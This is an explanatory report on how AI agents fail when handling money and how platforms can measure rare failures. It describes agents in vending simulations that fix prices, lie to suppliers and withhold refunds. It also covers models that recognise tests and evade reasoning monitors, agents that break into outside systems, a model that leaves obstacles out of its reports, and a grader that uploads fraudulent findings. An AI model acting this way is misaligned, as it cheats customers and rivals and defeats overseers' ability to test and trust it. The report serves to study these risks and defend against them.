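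Pash at first suspected prompt injection, but none of these cases seems to have involved one. The people dealing with the agents asked for something and got more than they could have expected. The man with the story about his uncle wanted $320. The Swiss businessman may only have been selling a sponsorship. The clearest example of someone exploiting an agent's abilities involves its own user. In October The Verge showed that a user could have Muse reserve goods at The RealReal, a resale site, by repeatedly adding them to the basket, according to Infobae's *Muse, el asistente de compras con IA de Meta* (2026). The site then updated its defences.

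Better models would help with some of these failures more than others. A more capable model might have noticed that 52 million coins were far too many for $300, and might have followed Heyneman's instructions more closely. But even a perfect model would have lost its conversation if the scaffold crashed, and Muse would have sent Robb's address with any model that followed the template he had approved. Caps on individual payments, discussed later, would have stopped the Lobstar Wilde transfer whatever the cause, but would have done little to prevent the Davos agreement or the purchase of the $31 eggs.

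The agents were also poor sources of information about their own mistakes. Fowler got the correct total from his card company, Pash heard about the transfer from people tagging him on X, and Robb learned of the pickup after the buyer had gone. A platform should therefore notify users immediately from its own payment records. The card company's alert came too late to stop Fowler's order, but it showed him the right amount within minutes.

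An agent can also lose money without exceeding its authority. ForkLog mentions that Kevin Xu, the head of Alpha AI, gave an agent a portfolio and told it to make $1 million. The agent tried 25 strategies, wrote more than 3,000 reports and lost everything. Xu had asked it to trade, and stricter permissions would not have improved its strategies.

### How common are these failures?

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these stories, because nobody has counted the transactions that went well. The stories also reached the public for unusual reasons. Fowler and Robb were testing agents for an audience, and Lobstar Wilde had thousands of followers and a coin whose price rose with publicity. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, lists the egg purchase based only on The Washington Post's column. In Semafor's *How I jailbroke an AI agent*, another case came out almost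 by accident when a reporter pressed an agent for its logs and learned that a different agent had lost its email access after placing a £1,426 catering order without approval.

Successes get even less attention. In *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*, CBS News interviewed Megan Roszak, an executive coach whose agent handled returns to online shops and got her $250 back. Another user's agent found a $60 claim from a legal settlement. These are also selected examples, from satisfied customers of one company, which keeps human assistants on call for jobs its agent can't finish.

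A few businesses have published counts of purchases made through outside assistants. Infobae reports that Uber completed only four rides booked this way in the third quarter of 2026, and about 500 Uber Eats orders in the week of Halloween. DoorDash handled "several hundred" such orders, against 993 million orders in total in its latest quarter. These figures may leave out purchases by agents that use the ordinary website under a customer's login. There are also too few orders to learn much about rare errors. If one order in 1,000 went wrong, a company that had handled 500 would still have about a 61% chance of seeing no failures.

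The lack of known attackers is not very reassuring either. A thief has good reason to keep quiet, and a user whose agent overpays a dishonest shop may assume the agent made an ordinary mistake. Agents in bank accounts would be a more valuable target, but TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* points out that the recent reports about them do not establish any financial losses.

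## How do agents behave when they trade and compete with each other?

Most of the cases so far involved one agent dealing with people. Few agents do business with each other for real money yet, so the evidence on how they compete comes mainly from simulations. In the best known of these, agents run vending machines.

### A vending machine and $500

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. Its score is its bank balance at the end. The agent searches for wholesalers, orders stock by email, moves goods from a storeroom to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, season, weather and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

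Andon Labs, which tests how well AI agents run businesses, made this version messier than its first. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or change the terms after agreeing to a deal, deliveries arrive late, and customers ask for refunds. Each refund reduces the balance used to score the agent.

A second version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several agents' machines at the same location. The agents can email each other, trade stock and cooperate, but each gets its own score. Customers nearly always choose the cheapest drink, so a price war costs all the agents money, and an agreement to keep prices high would benefit all of them at the customers' expense.

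The best agent in the single-player version, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finishes with $15,515 on average. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to the research group Epoch AI. The agents are still fairly poor at business, and their misconduct may change as they get better at it.

### Conduct from one release to the next

When Andon Labs tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that it also steered competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this several simulated months later. According to Claude World, it got a 40% discount by falsely telling a supplier that it bought from nobody else. Inc. reports that it offered a customer a $3.50 refund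 and then decided not to pay it. In its end-of-year review, the model listed avoiding refunds among its successful strategies.

Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) found no cases of deception and less frequent price-fixing. But in one game the model agreed to coordinate prices, raised its main drinks prices by about 34%, and noted that "the collusion held perfectly". It also threatened competitors with a price war if they undercut the agreed price.

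Two weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reversed much of this progress. In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 10% of the time, so those runs alone are only moderate evidence. Fable 5 also had more chances to collude because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but the share of its emails that concerned coordination was more than double Opus 4.8's.

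Claude Opus 5, which followed in July, proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games and invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers. It broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It refunded customers a total of $8.54 in six games.

The broken price-fixing agreements are harder to judge than the invented quotes. When an agent abandons one, drinks usually get cheaper, so customers may gain, but the other agent loses. TechFeed describes how Opus 5 dropped a deal with Kimi K3 and did not tell it for a week, while both rivals undercut Kimi K3's prices. If agents are to make lawful contracts for their users, such as a fixed price for a month's supplies, a willingness to abandon agreements without notice is a serious fault.

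TechFeed also notes that Anthropic had reported a lower rate of deception for Opus 5 than for its other recent models, five days before Andon Labs published these results. Both findings could be right, because Anthropic used standard audits and Andon Labs used a competition for profit. A marketplace platform therefore shouldn't rely on a model maker's general honesty score.

The latest results show both progress and decline. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it still refused refunds and lied to suppliers. In one run, it was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the fake quote.

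OpenAI's models had a better record until GPT-6 Sol. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena while quoting real prices to suppliers and refunding its customers, although it joined some price cartels in those games. GPT-6 Astra never lied. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs saw lying to suppliers. It also kept goods it had never paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

| Model | Results published in 2026 | Price-fixing | Lying to suppliers |
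|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Organised a cartel | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | Yes, but less often | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Proposed it repeatedly | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | In all six games | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | Rejected it about thirty times | Yes |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | None | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | September | None | Yes |

Conduct did not improve steadily, and price-fixing and lying did not change together: Opus 5.5 stopped fixing prices but kept lying. Any single step in the table calls for caution, because Andon Labs ran only a handful of games per model and the opponents changed. A model may collude less because its rivals refuse, but that can't explain Opus 5.5's record, since it rejected collusion in its own reasoning. Bad memory alone doesn't explain the lies either. In the September tests, Andon Labs counted a false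 price as a lie only if the true price was in the model's context or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

A platform that switches to a newer model should repeat its behaviour tests, even if the new model scores higher on everything else.

### Does misconduct pay?

Some of the lies made money, such as the one that won Opus 4.6 its 40% discount. But GPT-6 Astra, which never lied, had the highest score, and Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers and still earned less than Opus 5. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers and came second with $14,428, according to Andon Labs, so the scores don't show whether lying helps or hurts overall.

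Opus 4.8 was better behaved than Opus 4.7 and made much less money, but honesty did not cause its worst losses. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and it often left its machine mostly empty. Andon Labs suspects a memory problem. At the highest reasoning setting, the model wrote about five times as much text, so the scaffold had to replace older text with summaries more than twice as often. The model did much better with less reasoning.

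### Were the agents only following orders?

These agents were told to make money. Manthorpe (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that the model's instructions were to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance". According to hugobowne, in *Andon Labs*, the agents in the games that Andon Labs ran with Claude Mythos Preview also learned that only the most profitable would survive the year. One view is that the agents were playing the game they had been given, and that a better instruction would solve the problem. In support of this view, no real customer lost a refund, and people bluff at poker without being dishonest in their jobs.

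The instructions probably contributed, but they don't explain why the models behaved so differently when all of them were told to maximise their balance. GPT-6 Astra made the most money without lying, and Opus 5.5 rejected collusion as unacceptable without being told to. Nobody told the agents that they could lie to suppliers, whereas poker players agree in advance that bluffing is part of the game.

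Some models recognised that they were doing something wrong. Fable 5 described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered presenting a price agreement as "market stabilization" to have plausible deniability. Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against it, and later proposed price floors anyway. But Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids whatever is easiest to detect. That explanation doesn't fit well with proposing cartels by email, which leaves a written record. Fable 5 may instead have learned a firmer rule against fraud than against collusion.

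Researchers could test this directly by repeating the games with an added instruction to obey competition law and be truthful. If the misconduct stopped, platforms could add the same instruction. If it continued, as the attack on Hugging Face did despite clear rules, they would need stronger safeguards. Either way, real users also give one-sided instructions. For example, people who ask an agent to sell a sofa for as much as possible rarely tell it not to invent a rival bidder.

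The agents often knew they were in a simulation, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret. Opus 4.6 worked this out without being told. Fable 5 reasoned it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. Such models might treat real customers better. But Opus 4.8 refused to join one cartel because it was "probably against the rules", and Andon Labs thinks fear of punishment, rather than ethics, explained most of its refusals. An agent with that motive might behave worse in a real market where nobody was checking.

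According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs argues that nobody has established whether models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business. If an agent can't, it could cheat real customers even if it only means to cheat simulated ones. Mythos 5's attacks on outside systems support his argument, since the model kept writing that real systems were simulated.

### Shops with real customers

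Agents have also run real shops, usually with the goal of making a profit. By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and people did the physical work. The instructions for the machine at Anthropic, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

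Agents in real deployments had more trouble with spending than with greed. In December 2025, an agent running a kiosk at The Wall Street Journal with a starting balance of $1,000 ruined itself financially by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish (Futurism). Agents later improved. Before a 2026 conference, about 25 editors and reporters from Fortune tried to break an agent called Vendo. It refused to buy firearms, edible insects or marijuana, even though one editor forged a letter from the hotel (Fortune, 2026).

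Andon Labs has since opened a shop, Andon Market, and a café, and has put two agents, Luna and Mona, to work in retail. Petersson told Fortune that agents do best when the business is simple. The café and the shop are harder than a vending machine because they involve contractors, baristas and city regulators. Distill Intelligence, summarising Andon Labs' posts, puts Mona's sales at 44,000 Swedish kronor. Mona accepted a loss on an event in return for publicity. A human manager might have made the same choice, so the loss alone doesn't show that Mona failed.

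None of these accounts describes a cartel, but that is only weak reassurance because the agents dealt mainly with people and had few chances to make agreements with rival shops. The early shops also used models much less capable than those that colluded in the Arena. A stronger test would put agents in charge of two real shops on the same street, with staff reading the agents' messages before they go out.

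### Harm from actions that are each allowed

Price-fixing is hard for a platform to notice because the agents may have permission for every step. Suppose two agents each buy cans of cola for $1. When they compete, they sell 100 cans a day between them at $1.20 and make $20 in profit. If they agree to charge $2 and sales drop to 80 cans, they make $80. Both agents are allowed to set their own prices and send email, so no single action exceeds their permissions. A spending cap doesn't help, because together they now spend $80 a day on cans instead of $100.

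If the platform could read the messages on both sides, it would see any agreement between agents to keep prices high. It would also need to look for prices that rise together without a rise in costs, because programs can learn by trial and error to keep prices high without sending any messages.

A market can also suffer when agents make no agreement. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a European Central Bank bulletin, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) studied this with a simulated mutual fund. Several AI investors each decided independently whether to keep their shares or redeem them for cash. A very weak fund fails whatever they do, and a very strong one survives even if they all redeem, but a fund between those extremes fails only if enough investors redeem.

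To see why this is unstable, suppose that redeeming a share pays a certain $0.90, while keeping it pays $1.10 if the fund survives and nothing if it fails. An investor should stay only if the chance of survival is above about 82% (0.90/1.10). In the middle range, that chance depends on what the other investors do, so each investor does best by doing what they expect the others to do.

Anand and colleagues compared investors based on language models with investors that used Q-learning, an older method in which a program learns from the results of its own choices. In its simplest form, the program keeps a value Q for each action and updates it after each payoff r:

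Q ← Q + α(r − Q),

where α sets how quickly it learns. With α = 0.1 and the payoffs above, a program that values staying at $1.10 lowers this to $0.99 after one failure and $0.89 after a second. Leaving, at $0.90, now looks better. Once the program leaves every time, it no longer finds out that the fund usually survives, so it has little chance to correct its view. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too.

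The Q-learning investors all redeemed their shares, even when the fund was strong enough to survive without them, and this outcome was bad for all of them. The investors based on language models never redeemed when the fund was strong. When the fund's strength was in the middle range, some redeemed and others did not. They were identical and had the same instructions, but they formed different beliefs about what the others would do. When the researchers gave each one slightly different private information about the fund's health, their beliefs converged and they acted alike. The Q-learning investors did not respond to this information.

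The result favours language models, at least in this game. But they reasoned from a description of the game and did not learn from earlier payoffs. A deployed agent that records its losses in a memory file might gradually develop the same exaggerated fear of staying invested. Acting alike also does not guarantee stability, because investors who act alike can all stay or all leave.

### When many agents share a model

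Copies of one language model can deepen a simulated market crash, despite the split in the ECB game. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured how three models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek traded a single holding, then let hundreds of agents that decided in the same way trade in a simulated market. When 400 agents used a model that sells as prices fall, a crash modelled on the one in May 2010 deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%. No attacker was involved, and each agent only sold its own shares.

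False news had a similar effect. All three models sold everything they held after one fake headline, and with 400 agents the market crashed in every run.

The two studies are compatible. In the middle range of the fund game, nothing in the instructions favoured one belief over another, so the agents split. But a falling price or an alarming headline pushes every copy toward the same decision. A platform can't assume that random variation between runs will make its agents act differently when that would be most useful.

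As with repeated runs of one agent, independent mistakes by many agents largely cancel in a market, while a mistake they all share, such as misreading the same company report, does not. Using different models helps less than one might expect. Wang and Saxena cite a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. The usual formula for the effective number of independent forecasters is

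n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of forecasters and ρ is the correlation between their errors. For ten forecasters to be worth 1.4, ρ must be about 0.68. At that correlation even a thousand forecasters would be worth less than 1.5.

Wang and Saxena also reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents to see whether each could foresee a crash, react quickly, contain its losses and recover. Twelve got no credit on at least one of these. None of the papers described a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model to respond. Seven of the designs had published code, but none of that code limited losses or the size of a holding independently of the model, so a model making bad trades would also have to decide whether to stop.

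These systems are research prototypes, and none of the published code can place an order by itself. A developer who turned one into a product could add the missing limits. The concern is that developers copy these designs, the most popular of which has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub. The ratings also involve judgement. When Wang and Saxena had a language model rate the same systems, it disagreed with them on 53% of the individual scores, so the absence of a loss limit in the code is a firmer finding than any score for foresight.

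The size of the simulated crashes is less certain, because it depends on how much of the market the agents hold. Each agent sold everything in one order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. Four hundred small accounts would hardly affect the share price of a very large company, but they could move the price of a thinly traded stock. Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading agents by September 2026, though the simulation doesn't show how many of those would act alike.

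None of the 300 runs with a fake headline triggered the pause that American exchanges apply when a large stock moves too fast. Automatic halts and fixed loss limits outside the model prevented both kinds of damage across 15 variations of the simulated market. A broker that hosts many agents could also watch for a large share of them placing the same order at the same time, which no single user can see.

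## What can tests and incident records tell a platform about rare failures?

A platform can test its agents on thousands of payments, find nothing wrong, and still see failures every day once real customers arrive. If n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is the upper limit at 95% confidence. After 3,000 trials without a failure, one payment in 1,000 might still go wrong, which would mean about 1,000 bad payments a day on a platform that processes a million payments daily. Lowering the upper limit to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

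### Where the 3 comes from

Suppose each payment goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n payments in a row all go right is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so taking logarithms of both sides gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

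If the true rate were higher than this, fewer than one test in 20 would have no failures. The true rate may be much lower, but the trials can't show whether it is. An agent that fails once in 5,000 payments would pass a 3,000-payment test 55% of the time.

A single failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. After one failure, a platform would need about 4.7 million trials in total, with no more failures, to support the same claim as three million trials without any. If it fixes the fault, it can't count the earlier trials, because those tested the agent before the repair. A trial also counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a failure. If the platform's checks catch only half of all wrong payments, the bound for a run with no recorded failures doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

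Concentrating on risky cases reduces the number of trials a platform needs. Agents have often misbehaved when something blocked their usual route, so a platform might run 3,000 trials in which the card is declined. If all of them are clean, the failure rate in such cases is probably below one in 1,000. If declined cards make up 1% of payments, failures in these cases would then affect at most one payment in 100,000. Random sampling would need about 300,000 trials to include as many declined cards. But the 3,000 trials don't test the other 99% of payments, so the platform has to guess correctly which cases are risky.

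### Why real evidence is weaker

Trials are rarely independent. In METR's data, an agent's repeated runs at a task usually all succeeded or all failed. Suppose a tester runs 100 payment tasks 30 times each, and failures on the same task have a correlation of 0.5. The formula that reduced ten correlated forecasters to 1.4 independent ones also applies here. It makes each task's 30 runs equivalent to about 1.9 independent runs, and all 3,000 equivalent to about 194, so the bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%. Running 3,000 different tasks once each would be much more informative, provided they aren't all copies of one template.

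Correlation also affects when failures happen. On a platform that makes a million payments a day, a failure rate of one in a million could mean one bad payment every day, or none for a year until a large biller redesigns its invoices and 365 payments go wrong in one morning.

Tests also leave out situations that occur in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits, which try to provoke misbehaviour. Fixed tests cover only known risks in selected settings, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*. Audits can find new problems but don't show how often those problems occur in real work, because the results depend on the auditor's methods, access and resources.

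Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misconduct as serious as Mythos 5's attack on outside systems. It had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the rules. OpenAI's tests also missed unwanted behaviour, which the company found by monitoring its staff's use of a model. It then paused the internal deployment to build new safeguards, as thezvi describes in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*. A payment platform that has never tested a refund to a closed account has the same kind of gap in its testing, however many ordinary refunds it has tested.

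### Models that recognise tests

Some models behave differently when they suspect a test. OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, than in GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes this finding from the model's system card, the developer's report on a new model's tests and risks. Thezvi adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without mentioning it. If an agent follows the rules only when it thinks someone is checking, a platform can learn little from even three million clean trials about how the agent behaves with customers.

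Developers look for signs that a model has detected a test partly by reading its written reasoning. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read this reasoning, so the absence of a remark such as "this looks like a test" is weak evidence that the model did not detect the test.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it would be in real use. Anthropic recreated Mythos 5's attack as a simulation, and the model did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. In about three quarters of those harmful runs, it seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the computers were real but decided the people it met were bots or actors. The model was right that it was in a simulation, so it might have been more careful outside one. But the original attack was on real systems, which is a reason to doubt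 this. RBC-Ukraine also describes an OpenAI study of "metagaming", which is roughly a model's reasoning about how it will be assessed. Models that did more of it heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

Because the bias can go either way, a platform can't correct for it by, say, doubling the failure rate it measured. But it can make its tests harder to recognise by giving the agent copies of real requests, with the same bills, emails and prices, and disconnecting the payment tool just before any money moves.

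### New models and old results

A bound from testing applies only to the model and scaffold tested. In Anthropic's simulation, Claude Opus 4.7 took a severely harmful action in 22% of runs, Opus 4.8 in 39%, Mythos 5 in 82% and Opus 5 in 31%. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high because an automated auditor was trying to provoke the models. Even so, tests of Opus 4.8 would have been a poor guide to Mythos 5.

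A platform that makes a million payments a day could collect three million trials within three days of switching models, but it would be testing the new model on its customers. Sending only a small share of payments through the new model at first would expose fewer customers but take longer. At 1%, the platform would need 300 days to collect three million trials, and the developer would probably have released another model by then.

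### Forecasting failures from a small sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. Two requests can both get safe answers in testing even if the chance of a dangerous answer is one in a billion for one and one in a thousand for the other. Researchers can calculate the chance of a specific answer by multiplying the model's token probabilities, without sampling a billion answers.

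The larger the set of requests, the riskier its worst member is likely to be. If p is the chance of failure on the riskiest of n requests, the forecast is

−ln p = C × n^(−a),

where C and a come from fitting the riskiest requests in the test. For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one-in-a-billion (10⁻⁹) chance of failure, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance. The number in the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 9 to 6. Another tenfold increase in requests should shrink it by a third again, to 4, or one in 10,000. Among a million requests, the worst should fail about one time in 60.

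The forecasts were fairly accurate. Jones and colleagues made them for sets of requests up to a thousand times larger than their test sets, and most of their forecasts for the riskiest request were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. But they checked the forecasts against more requests of the same kind, not against traffic from a live service.

A payment platform could use the same idea to calculate, for each of several thousand bills, the chance that its agent writes the yearly total of $720 instead of the monthly $60. It might then find the riskiest bills before any payment went wrong. It would need the model's token probabilities, which providers of commercial models often withhold. Long tasks are harder because an agent can reach the same wrong payment by many sequences of actions, each with its own probability. A forecast based on today's bills also can't account for a format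 that no biller has used yet.

### What developers publish about their own models

System cards do have a denominator, since they usually give the share of test runs in which a model misbehaved. But the developer chooses the tests and decides what goes into the card, and the results describe tests rather than live use. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. But GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. On a payment platform, such an obstacle could be a rejected transfer. Thezvi thinks even the unchanged scores are bad news, since tests tend to become more misleading over time while the challenges grow.

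OpenAI also publishes individual cases of misbehaviour, under a procedure it announced on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case, and investigators then assess whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports targets of six business days for cases ready to publish and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases have no deadline.

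OpenAI gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). That makes sense for research, because repeats of a familiar failure teach researchers little. But a platform also needs to know about repeats, because the fiftieth wrong payment of a familiar kind costs the customer as much as the first.

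OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, most from May or June, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The four it added that week all happened in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one, an internal model got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. The AI grader did not consistently flag this and marked some of the responses correct. In another case, from 6 October, an AI grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found.

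OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic. A rise in published cases could therefore reflect better detection rather than worse behaviour by the agents.

These reports don't say how many cases the incidents were drawn from, and OpenAI warns readers not to infer from them how often models misbehave. One report counts 27 task summaries in which a research model had inserted unrelated instructions, including some to disregard its normal constraints. Readers can't calculate a failure rate from that count without knowing how many summaries the model wrote in total.

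Outsiders have also found cases that OpenAI had not disclosed. Its agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, and researchers published the evidence. OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the case because it was similar to ones it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI has signed a European code of practice with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the wiki case doesn't fit neatly into either category. An unapproved $30 purchase probably wouldn't fit neatly into either category.

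When California sued OpenAI in November, Attorney General Rob Bonta cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Bulgarian article *Калифорния съди OpenAI* adds that he complained the company had withheld details the state requested. OpenAI replied that it had made serious and transparent efforts to understand the behaviour. The state may define incidents differently, so the 19 on OpenAI's published list can't be treated as a share of the 80. That list was never meant to be complete, since OpenAI called its first six reports an initial set, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*.

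### Anthropic's search through its own runs

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude broke into the systems of outside organisations. By publication, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion, so a count based on victims' complaints would have missed both.

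The review missed a fourth incident because the AI agent Anthropic had used to search for relevant runs overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

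Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Adding the fourth incident and using the wider search gives seven in 481 million, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is about 3,000 times lower because Anthropic searched far more transcripts, many of which had nothing to do with hacking, and not because Claude became safer. A more useful rate would divide the seven runs by the number in which Claude was trying to break into something while connected to the real internet.

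A search also finds only cases that match its criteria. For example, a search that starts from web addresses would miss an agent that paid the wrong amount through the correct payment tool.

### Why 3 in 141,006 and 10 in 122 are not comparable

Britain's AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 0.002%, so the British rate looks almost 4,000 times higher. But Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs, and counting affected runs in both cases cuts the ratio to about 1,900. The two rates still differ in several other ways.

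| | Anthropic's first review | AISI's review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 141,006 evaluation runs | 122 runs of one challenge, on two test networks |
| Internet access | Open by mistake in the affected runs | Open on purpose |
| What counted | Breaking into an outside organisation's systems | Going beyond the test's limits against real people or organisations, including failed attempts |
| Method | AI-driven search | Automated scan of all the runs, with expert analysis |

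Every agent in AISI's test could reach real people, while many of those in Anthropic's review may never have had a working connection. Mythos 5, which had by far the worst record in AISI's test, accounted for 35% of the runs there and probably a different share of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's review.

The runs at AISI also influenced each other, so a standard confidence interval around 10 in 122 would be too narrow, even for that test.

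Neither figure gives the chance that a shopping agent will misuse a card. To get that number, a platform has to count purchases in which the agent had access to a card and could have misused it.

### Public databases and outside assessors

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of AI incidents. It draws on press coverage, so it misses incidents that journalists don't report. It also doesn't record how much AI systems are used, so it can't show how often they fail. AI writes the summaries, which can introduce errors. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) says that agents breached Hugging Face and another company, Modal, but that none of them left OpenAI's network. The underlying article may have meant that no agent copied itself elsewhere, but a reader can't tell from the summary.

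The OECD monitor is useful for finding news stories about a type of failure, but less useful for engineers. Its entry on Lobstar Wilde, the agent that gave away its cryptocurrency, classifies the industry, the kind of harm and the people affected, without giving the balance the agent read or the transfer it requested.

Another list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It includes two incidents that companies shared anonymously but relies mostly on public reports, and it warns that companies may have kept much more severe incidents to themselves or never caught them. It grades each incident by how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop it, which is more useful to a platform than a general label such as "serious".

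Outside assessors can examine records that companies don't publish. OpenAI made agreements with four of them in November. IT Pro reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access like that of employees, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

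The assessors write their own reports, but the companies keep some control over what appears in them. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. With enough access, assessors could count how many runs a company searched and how many its monitors did not cover, which would supply the missing denominators. The assessments have already helped indirectly, since Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing files for METR.

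Assessors inside model companies are likely to miss what happens outside them. None of the four assignments at OpenAI that IT Pro describes covers purchases, and these assessors would not normally see how a bank has configured its own agent.

### What a financial platform should record

A financial platform has an advantage over all of these record-keepers because its ledger contains every payment, including the successful ones. Here is how it might record one wrong payment by the agent that confuses the two totals on a bill.

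| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Dates | Paid 3 March; discovered 9 March; customer told 9 March |
| Versions | Model, scaffold, instructions, tools and permissions in use; saved copy of the agent's memory |
| What the user authorised | This month's $60 bill, from the current account |
| What happened, from the ledger | $720 to the correct payee, from the correct account |
| What the agent reported | "Bill paid", with no amount |
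| Conditions | Bill shows monthly and yearly totals; no tool errors; no planted instructions found |
| How it came to light | Customer complaint; the monitor raised no alert |
| Loss | $660 overpaid and recovered on 20 March; $35 overdraft fee not recovered |
| What would have stopped it | Comparing the amount with the user's authorisation |
| Replays | $720 in 3 of 30; 0 of 30 with the yearly total removed |
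| Linked cases | 13 others, all involving this biller |
| Comparable payments | 140 to this biller; 210,000 for bills showing both totals; 9 million in all |

The last two rows give three failure rates for the same 14 mistakes. The agent made a mistake on one in 10 payments to this biller, one in 15,000 bills that show both totals, and about one in 640,000 payments overall. The platform should stop automatic payments to this biller at once, but it might have done nothing if it had looked only at the overall rate.

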